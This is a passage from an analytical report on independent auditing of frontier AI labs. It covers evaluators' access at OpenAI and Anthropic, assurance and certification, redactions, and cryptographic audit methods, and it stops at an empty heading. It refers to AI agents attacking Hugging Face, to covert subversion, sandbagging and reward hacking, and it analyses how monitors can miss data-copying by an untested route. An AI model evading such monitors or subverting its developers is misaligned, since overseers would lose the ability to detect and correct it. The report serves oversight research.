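| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, researchers who can give context | OpenAI selects the staff contacts and may withhold information for technical infeasibility, security risks or protection of intellectual property |
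| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from the run, records of what the model did in training and tests, records of misalignment monitoring | One training run; a second assignment, on monitors, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, documents supporting OpenAI's safety arguments, researchers who can give context | OpenAI approves the materials and contacts in advance; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
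| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing the models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo divides its assignment into four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
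3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another covering tests, internal use and detectability.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors catch each attempt independently with probability d, the chance that they miss all k attempts is (1 − d)ᵏ. For five attempts, that chance is about 0.03 percent if monitors catch 80 percent of attempts, and about 33 percent if they catch 20 percent. An empty record is therefore strong evidence only if Apollo can also show that the monitors work. The definition of subversion also matters, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and a narrow reading of "internal use" could exclude this best-known case.

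Apollo's six people have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigators. But the word "selected" in Apollo's list of materials means OpenAI still decides which models Apollo can examine. Apollo would have to assume that the models left out are no worse.

METR has more freedom within a narrower scope, a single large reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, which can also reward cheating that looks like success. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and designs its own searches and experiments. It receives records of the model's actions as well as the alerts, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. A run this large is a sensible place to begin because new kinds of misbehaviour may appear there first, but the results will not show whether models from other runs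 misbehave. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, says Transluce staff will work on site at OpenAI and investigate how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task). This is useful because OpenAI relies on such tests when it argues that a model is safe, and a good score is weak evidence of honesty if the tests miss deception. But Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and such a model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

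OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would see more models and learn how test results inform release decisions, a topic that none of the first four assignments covers directly.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, and Mowshowitz writes that it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Because Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, a regulator should give its published findings less weight as an outside check.

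### What Apollo may publish from a conversation

Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo can search the monitor's records and, if they show the gap, publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation. If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. Apollo can publish if OpenAI confirms it, though readers would then be relying on the company's word. If OpenAI declines, a reader who learns only of the refusal cannot tell whether the statement is false, OpenAI cannot find out, or the truth is embarrassing.

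The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken. But it does the most harm where no record is likely to exist, for example if a manager discouraged a team from raising a concern. Asking for confirmation may also expose the source.

OpenAI also limits which employees can talk to Apollo. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said these interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". An approved list makes blind spots harder to find, because the company fills it with people it already considers relevant. An employee who worries about being identified is also unlikely to ask to join it.

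Apollo has more freedom over the rest of its report. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR has similar terms at Anthropic, so the two companies differ more in what evaluators can see and whom they can ask. This access matters because auditors can judge the importance of a redaction if they have seen the document, but can say little about a document the company withheld from the start.

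### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, while it was negotiating with evaluators. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, all three were safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident.

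OpenAI disputed the two researchers' account. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them, and that close collaboration with independent safety organizations was a core part of its safety work.

The accounts may overlap. If the researchers gave evaluators information that company policy did not allow them to share, talking to evaluators was itself a real violation, and OpenAI could have dismissed them for it. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without knowing what the three shared and what the policy permitted.

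The dismissals may affect what evaluators can learn. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and his account of their fears is second-hand. Still, an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs has reason to be careful. Clear written permission to speak to evaluators would reduce that fear. OpenAI's approved list makes this permission clear for the people on it but may make everyone else more cautious.

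### The two arrangements and the five conditions

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses free tokens from them; Anthropic chose the evaluator | OpenAI chose all four and in many cases approves individual team members; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several viewpoints | Only METR has employee-like access; SecureBio and Faculty have less | Four organizations, all working on alignment and safeguards |
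| Transparency | Anthropic cannot veto findings; METR may publicly dispute redactions | Apollo may explain the effect of redactions and report refused attestations; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation | METR has no fee to lose, but needs the company's cooperation for access | METR has no fee to lose here either; further work by METR and Transluce depends on new agreements with OpenAI |
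| Access of a privileged employee | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | Materials selected for each assignment, approved staff contacts and, according to critics, no access to Slack, the company's messaging system |

Anthropic comes closer to meeting the letter's conditions on transparency and access. OpenAI does better on the number of organizations, though all four study related questions and none is assigned to biological or chemical risks. OpenAI's announcement also includes protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. Protection from retaliation is the hardest of the five conditions to satisfy by contract, because a company can decline to invite an evaluator back.

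Both companies also chose their own evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence, and better access does nothing to remove them.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with what Altman said in September. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Messages can show what staff said to one another before anyone wrote a formal report. Without them, Apollo relies more on documents and on people whom OpenAI has approved. Mowshowitz adds that the pilots are short and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

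Balesni says that during his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary, given Altman's public commitment, and says nobody had a good answer. All three of the dismissed researchers see the November terms as a retreat from that commitment.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each evaluator and has the final say over much of what they investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organization has sued OpenAI. Separate terms make it harder for outsiders to see which parts of the company nobody is examining, though they can be justified, since an expert in model internals needs different tools from someone reviewing tests.

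OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practices. OpenAI pointed out that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can use a set process to obtain company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

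Ahmad's argument is partly convincing, because an evaluator with a precise question and the right materials may produce a firmer result than one with broad access but no defined task. Apollo's four claims are specific enough that readers can later check each one against the evidence. The lack of formal standards is a weaker defence, because OpenAI already had a written benchmark in the minimum conditions the Forum had published two months earlier, and a working example in the broader arrangement Anthropic had announced in October.

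OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The first phase falls short of that pledge, because an employee in a comparable role could discuss a safety problem with a colleague without first involving the company. OpenAI may still close the gap in later phases. Apollo's assignment alone would run until mid-March 2027 even if it had begun on the day of the announcement.

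## What an auditor can publish and certify

How far a reader can rely on an audit depends partly on what kind of statement the auditor makes. An auditor might conclude both "the monitors caught 57 of 60 attempts" and "the company's monitoring is adequate" from the same week of work, but the second statement needs much more evidence.

### Four kinds of output

A test result is a record of what happened when the auditor ran a particular procedure. A finding of fact concerns something that existed or happened at the company, such as a monitor that was off for a week. An opinion is the auditor's judgment of whether the developer's argument supports its conclusion. A certificate is the auditor's statement that a model, system or organization met a published standard on a given date or over a given period.

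| Output | Example | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | "Staff received an alert within an hour for 57 of 60 attempts" | The auditor miscounted, or did not follow the procedure described |
| Finding of fact | "All monitors ran without a break from March to May" | The records were incomplete or the witnesses mistaken |
| Opinion | "The company's report does not justify its claim that agents cannot cause serious harm unnoticed" | The auditor misread the argument or overlooked evidence in it |
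| Certificate | "From March to May, the monitoring met version 2 of the standard" | Any of the above, or the auditor misapplied the standard |

METR's website lists its reviews of developers' risk assessments separately from its 15 model evaluation reports, and labels each evaluation to show whether the developer took part. Three of the evaluations, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models, had no developer involvement.

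The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Assessors may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. They may instead use their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A company can call any of this external testing, even though a biologist who helped design a test, for example, may not have judged whether the model is safe.

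### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have rules for reporting on matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's sustainability figures or its compliance with a regulation. The main international standard is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It requires the practitioner to measure the subject against suitable criteria that are available to the intended readers. It also distinguishes two levels of assurance.

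For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The conclusion takes a positive form: "In our opinion, the company complied with the standard in all material respects." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, though the assurance must still be meaningful to readers. The conclusion takes a negative form: "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not comply."

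ISAE 3000 sets no percentages, but an invented example shows the difference. Suppose one company in five has a serious breach. If the practitioner's work finds 95 percent of breaches, about 1 percent of companies with clean reports will still have one. If the work finds only 60 percent, about 9 percent will. The statement "nothing came to our attention" therefore tells readers little unless they know how thorough the work was.

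Most AI evaluators claim neither level, partly because they have no agreed criteria. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and readers struggle to compare the results. Evaluators also rarely get enough evidence, since a few days of testing through an interface cannot cover a whole company's practices. ISAE 3000 also requires practitioners to follow professional rules on ethics and quality control, so an audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest AI Assurance Level, which they call "limited assurance", would not automatically satisfy it.

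Many AI test reports resemble what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner carries out specified steps and reports the results without giving any assurance. Such reports are legitimate as long as nobody presents them as a conclusion about safety.

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner gives a qualified conclusion when the subject is acceptable except for a stated problem, an adverse conclusion when it is materially and pervasively wrong, and a disclaimer when there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. AI auditors could usefully adopt the distinction between an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer, because a regulator should respond differently to a claim the auditor found to be wrong than to one the auditor could not see enough to judge.

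### An adverse opinion on Anthropic's February report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its review of 8 May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides the weaknesses in the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

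METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence here because customers had been using the model for about three months and had good reason to announce such a success, but it would be poor evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

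In accounting terms, METR gave an adverse opinion on Anthropic's argument but not on the level of risk. "METR rejects Anthropic's safety case" and "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would both have been defensible headlines, but either one alone would have misled readers. An auditor can make this less likely by stating both judgements in the same sentence, as METR did in its summary.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review covering the anticipated changes. METR also recommended a larger survey with finer response options, and other evidence that might give earlier warning of rapid progress.

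Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August edition that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A reader who saw only the "low" rating would miss this disagreement about how close the danger was.

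### What a certificate has to contain

A certificate needs a precise claim and a published standard to measure that claim against. "The model is safe" is too vague to certify because nobody can tell what evidence would contradict it.

The certificate must also identify the exact version. According to The Indian Express, METR's November report on Anthropic referred to unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and METR understood that the company used other codenames internally. These labels are enough to describe a trend, but a customer could not match them to a product. A certificate could instead include a cryptographic commitment to the weights. It should also list the standing instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards.

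Readers need to know what period the evidence covers and when the auditor signed. If the auditor judged a document, readers also need to know which version. For example, METR wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6.

A list of the evidence an auditor used shows where it depended on the developer. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR listed the public evidence by category, including capability tests, alignment audits, the behaviour of deployed models and information about safeguards. A certificate should also list the non-public evidence, anything the developer refused to provide, the trust assumptions and the events that would invalidate it.

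### Why a change to the system can void a certificate

Retraining changes the weights, so earlier test results describe a different model. The size of the update doesn't reliably predict its effect. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, training on a single worked example could raise a model's score on hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points.

A new tool can give agents an untested way to copy data, even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a company starts letting its internal agents send email, but its monitors read only the commands that agents run. The monitors may still catch 57 of 60 attempts to copy data by the old routes, but nobody has tested them on attempts to copy it by email.

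Changes to safeguards can greatly affect the chance that someone who keeps trying will succeed. In the earlier example, a model gave usable instructions in 40 percent of unprotected attempts, and a filter stopped 95 percent of those. If an update lowers the share the filter stops to 80 percent, the chance of getting usable instructions at least once in 50 independent attempts rises from about 64 percent to about 98 percent.

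The developer may not know that a safeguard has changed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) that it had not noticed earlier. The company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed no higher than "low". A certificate that lapsed only when the developer reported a change would have remained in force throughout such a gap. Regular tests by the auditor and a fixed expiry date would give better protection.

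The auditor can agree in advance to repeat a test after certain changes, because a certificate that became void after every minor update would be useless for systems that change weekly. For the invented monitoring exercise, the auditor might repeat all 60 attempts and again require at least 57 alerts. A monitor that catches 85 percent of attempts would pass about 1.5 percent of the time, and one that catches 95 percent would pass about 65 percent of the time. A shorter test that required 20 alerts from 20 attempts would take less work but fail many good monitors. The weaker monitor would pass about 4 percent of the time, and the better one would pass only 36 percent of the time.

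### A certificate for the example claim

The certificate below covers the narrower version of "our internal agents cannot cause serious harm unnoticed". The standard and all the details are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 March to 31 May, the company met section 4 of the Agent Monitoring Standard, version 2: staff must receive an alert within an hour for at least 85 percent of attempts by internal agents to copy confidential data out of the company |
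| Conclusion | Limited assurance: based on the work listed here, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not meet section 4 |
| Versions | Agent models A and B, identified by commitments to their weights; monitor release 3.2; tools and permissions as listed in the annex |
| Dates | Exercise from 6 to 17 April; review of records from 1 to 12 June; signed on 15 June |
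| Evidence seen | 60 attempts directed by evaluators, with 57 timely alerts; monitor settings and outage records for all three months; private interviews with nine staff. The company refused access to one project's logs |
| Main assumptions | The list of internal agents is complete. An agent acting on its own initiative hides an attempt no better than one following instructions. The annex gives five more |
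| Not covered | Harm other than the copying of data; agents in customers' products; what staff do after an alert |
| End of validity | 30 September, or earlier if the company retrains either model, gives agents a new way to send data out, changes a monitor, or learns that an assumption is false. The company must tell the auditor within two working days, and the auditor then marks the certificate as suspended on a public page |

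Once the certificate expires, readers no longer have the auditor's support for assuming that the monitoring works as well as it did from March to May. Expiry does not make the statement about those months false.

The refused logs could hold the only records of agents trying to copy data. An auditor who thinks so should withhold the certificate or exclude that project from the claim. The company could not honestly advertise that auditors had certified its agents as unable to cause serious harm. The auditor can discourage such advertising by requiring the company to publish the claim, the exclusions and the expiry date wherever it mentions the certificate.

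### What a reader can infer from a redaction

Readers can't assume that anything a developer removes is unfavourable, because an AI company also has reasons to hide favourable evidence. For example, the evidence might reveal a training method that competitors would copy. Only a developer with no such reasons would gladly publish all its good news, so that readers could infer bad news from what it removed.

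The auditor can therefore help by saying whether the missing material matters. Suppose a reader thinks, from experience, that 20 percent of redacted passages contain evidence on which a report's conclusions depend. If the auditor may not comment, the reader has no reason to change that estimate. If the auditor may comment, and flags 90 percent of the important redactions and 5 percent of the others, a flagged passage has an 82 percent chance of being important (0.18/0.22) and an unflagged one has a chance of less than 3 percent (0.02/0.78).

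When an auditor is allowed to comment on redactions, its silence is informative too, but only if readers know it may comment and it is willing to do so. If the auditor flags only 30 percent of the important redactions because it wants to be invited back, an unflagged redaction still has a 16 percent chance of being important, so readers learn very little from the silence.

Redacted evidence can also be important without being bad for the developer. It may support the auditor's conclusion, count against it or be ambiguous. An auditor who saw the evidence has already taken it into account, but the redaction prevents the reader from checking the auditor's judgement.

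Developers can also withhold information without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. Yet the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, of which readers saw only a summary. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to exclude this evidence. A statement about redactions can therefore reassure readers about the deleted passages without covering material that was never in the document.

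### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR a great deal of evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, but let the public see little of that evidence. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon limit it.

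METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw, including benchmark scores for internal models, data on training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, surveys, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

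*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models. The scores therefore came from Anthropic's own tests. METR's report consists mainly of findings about Anthropic's records and judgements about what they mean, so it depends on those records being accurate.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple near 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, roughly 80 percent by its subjective estimate, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed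 several times as it received more detailed information.

The most precise public evidence is less certain than it looks. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Brinsa explains that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Writing code 12 times as fast may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers may still have to wait for training runs.

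METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

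METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders cannot easily assess this evidence or reconcile it with other evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words as quoted by Brinsa. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could state that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. In November it could tell readers only where such material was missing.

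Mowshowitz infers that the public version is only the case METR was allowed to make, and that the private case is stronger. This is plausible because METR's judgement drew on more than the published benchmark scores. But METR called much of the hidden evidence ambiguous and reported disagreement within its team, so readers cannot assume that all of it points towards faster acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He promised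 Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

His safety argument is credible, because an exact account of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to speed it up. But it would also help Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction served safety or the company. Investors also had a stake in the answer. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic planned to offer its shares to the public later that month.

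Neither concern prevents a few trusted outsiders from reading the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should demand a copy. A second team of auditors, bound to secrecy, could also read the 100 pages and say whether they would have reached METR's conclusions. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on one organization's interpretation of it.

Even with heavy redactions, METR could correct a misleading impression. In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration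 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

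## What cryptography and secure hardware can prove to an auditor

Readers of METR's November report had to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that Anthropic had removed. For some facts, a developer can avoid this by using cryptography to prove a statement about a hidden file to anyone who wants to check it, without revealing the file. Secure hardware can do something similar with much less computation, if everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer. Both methods suit narrow questions, such as whether a particular model gave a particular answer.

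### Secrets on both sides

The developer wants to keep its weights and training data secret from the auditor, who in turn needs to keep the test questions secret. If the developer gets the questions and trains a model on them, a high score may reflect memorization. This can happen by accident, for example if old test logs end up in the training data. The auditor then has to write new questions, which is slow work in a field such as virology. Some questions about weapons are also dangerous to circulate.

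In an audit through an ordinary API, the weights stay secret on the developer's servers, but the developer can read every question the auditor sends. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but the auditor has to trust that promise. If the auditor runs the weights on its own computers, the questions stay secret, but the developer has to trust the auditor to keep the weights secure.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe how such worries hold back outside testing: developers restrict access for security reasons, so evaluators lack the information they need. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the report after three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. It lists seven kinds of risk from outside access:

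- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the work has ended

Most of these risks threaten the developer's secrets or its model, although accidental exposure could also reveal an auditor's questions. Google supported the project, and the list is better evidence of what developers fear than of how auditors behave.

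### Secure rooms

The simplest protection is a controlled room at the developer's offices. The developer supplies the computers, blocks outside connections, records what the auditor does and inspects whatever leaves. Hurel and colleagues base their recommendations on established security principles, such as giving each person the least access the job requires, ending access on a set date, and planning as if an attacker were already inside. They classify each measure as technical, procedural or contractual and assign it to the developer, the evaluator or both.

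A room like this suits documents and interviews. The Hugging Face investigators did much of their work at OpenAI's offices, and METR's team has office space at Anthropic. The room does little to keep test questions from the developer, because the auditor has to type them into the developer's machines. It also gives outsiders no new way to check the result, since they still have only the auditor's account of what happened inside.

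Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels and put the raw chain of thought in the first. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same levels but put it in the second. A developer and an auditor who both agree to "AL1" could therefore have different expectations about whether it includes the raw chain of thought.

### Enclaves and the chip maker's signature

An enclave is an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. It lets two parties who distrust each other combine their secrets on one machine:

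1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that loads a model, asks it the test questions, marks the answers and releases only the score. Both can read the program's source code.
2. The machine loads the program into the enclave, and the processor calculates a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a public key. The matching secret key exists only inside the enclave.
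4. Each party checks the signature and the measurement. The developer then encrypts the weights with the public key, and the auditor encrypts the questions.
5. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases the score with a hash of the model. The processor signs this result too.

The signed reports are hardware attestations, unrelated to the formal attestations that Apollo can request from OpenAI, which are statements by the company. The enclave is in effect an attempt to build in hardware what cryptographers call the ideal functionality, an imaginary party that cannot be corrupted.

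For *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an enclave-based prototype and used it to run typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Their design protects the developer's and the auditor's data and lets users verify later that they are dealing with the model that passed. An enclave generally needs far less extra computing than a zero-knowledge proof because it runs the model directly, without constructing a proof of every calculation.

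An auditor who relies on secure hardware must also trust the chip maker, which puts a secret key in each processor and vouches for the matching public key, much as a certificate authority vouches for a website. The auditor has to assume that the chip has no flaw that lets its owner read the enclave or extract the key, and that the chip maker has kept its own signing keys safe and will revoke the keys of chips that attackers have broken. Anyone who extracts a key can sign a genuine-looking report about an enclave that doesn't exist. The chip maker may also have a commercial interest in the outcome if the audited developer is one of its large customers.

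Hardware attestation is available now but covers only the threats that the vendor declares, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out. For the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to run AI models, those threats exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer mainly fears hackers and dishonest staff, whereas the audited party may own the machine and have sole access to it for months. The parties could put the machine in someone else's data centre, but they would then have to trust the people who guard it.

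Developers have their own reasons to build this technology. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents Anthropic's research on tools to protect its model weights and its users' data. An auditor may therefore be able to use tools that the developer wanted anyway.

### A proof-based audit, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor rely on mathematics instead of the chip maker's signature. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model refuses dangerous biology requests, and to pass, the model must refuse at least 198 of the auditor's 200 questions.

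The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights:

c = H(w, r)

Here w is the weights, r is a secret random value and H is a hash function. Nobody can feasibly find different weights that give the same c, so the developer cannot substitute another model later. Keeping r secret prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights. Without r, anyone who suspected that the model was a copy of a published one could hash the published weights and compare the result with c.

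The auditor and the developer then fix the test. The auditor publishes a commitment to the questions, the marking rule and the pass mark, so it cannot change them after seeing the answers. It reveals the questions only after c is public, so that if the developer trained the model on them, the weights would no longer match c.

This protects the questions for one audit only. A zero-knowledge proof of this kind hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer has to read the questions to run the model and could then train its next model on them. An auditor who wants to reuse the questions needs an enclave.

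Next, the developer runs the model and proves that the developer knows a w and an r that produce c, that the model with weights w gives answer yᵢ to question xᵢ for every i from 1 to 200, and that at least 198 of the answers pass under the marking rule.

The third part is unnecessary if the auditor may read the answers and mark them directly. It is useful when the answers must stay secret, for instance because the two failures contain real instructions. But a proof can cover only a marking rule written as a program. Such a rule is easy to write for multiple-choice questions, but judging whether an answer would help a novice grow a pathogen takes an expert, or a second AI model whose mistakes would affect the score.

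Finally, the developer offers the model to customers and proves that the answers they receive come from weights that match c. The table shows which trust assumptions the auditor no longer needs after each step.

| Step | No longer taken on trust | Still taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | The developer has not swapped or retrained the model since publishing c | Somebody actually uses the committed model |
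| Fixed questions and pass mark | The developer did not train the model on the revealed questions, and the auditor did not move the pass mark | The questions had not leaked earlier, and they are a good test |
| Proof of the answers and the score | The answers came from the committed weights, and the total is correct | The proof system and the checking software have no flaw, and the model behaves the same way outside the test |
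| Proof of customers' answers | The checked answers came from the tested weights | The unchecked answers did too, and the filters, tools and permissions match those in the test |

A developer could also prove how it trained a model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the training data and the weights, then proves that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask a question about the data, such as whether they include a particular copyrighted image, and receive an answer with a proof.

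ZkAudit's approach would address a developer's claim that it did not train its model on the test questions. But ZkAudit was demonstrated on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than frontier language models, and it did not hide the model's architecture. Nobody is known to have proved a frontier training run this way.

### Why checking takes less work than calculating

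Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how somebody can check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The checker picks a column of random numbers, v, and tests whether

A(Bv) = Cv

Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while this test takes 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion. If C is wrong and the checker works with whole numbers modulo a prime q, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/q, which is negligible when q is near two billion.

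A zero-knowledge system must do this without showing the checker the matrices. The developer commits to the hidden numbers and the intermediate results before it learns the random values, so it cannot adjust them to pass. It also masks these values so that the checker learns only whether the equations hold. Working systems are more complex than Freivalds' test, but they too replace a long calculation with checks of a few equations at random points.

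These equations need exact arithmetic, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds at every step, and the rounding can differ between machines. Many proof systems therefore use a version of the model converted to whole numbers.

### What FlashProve costs

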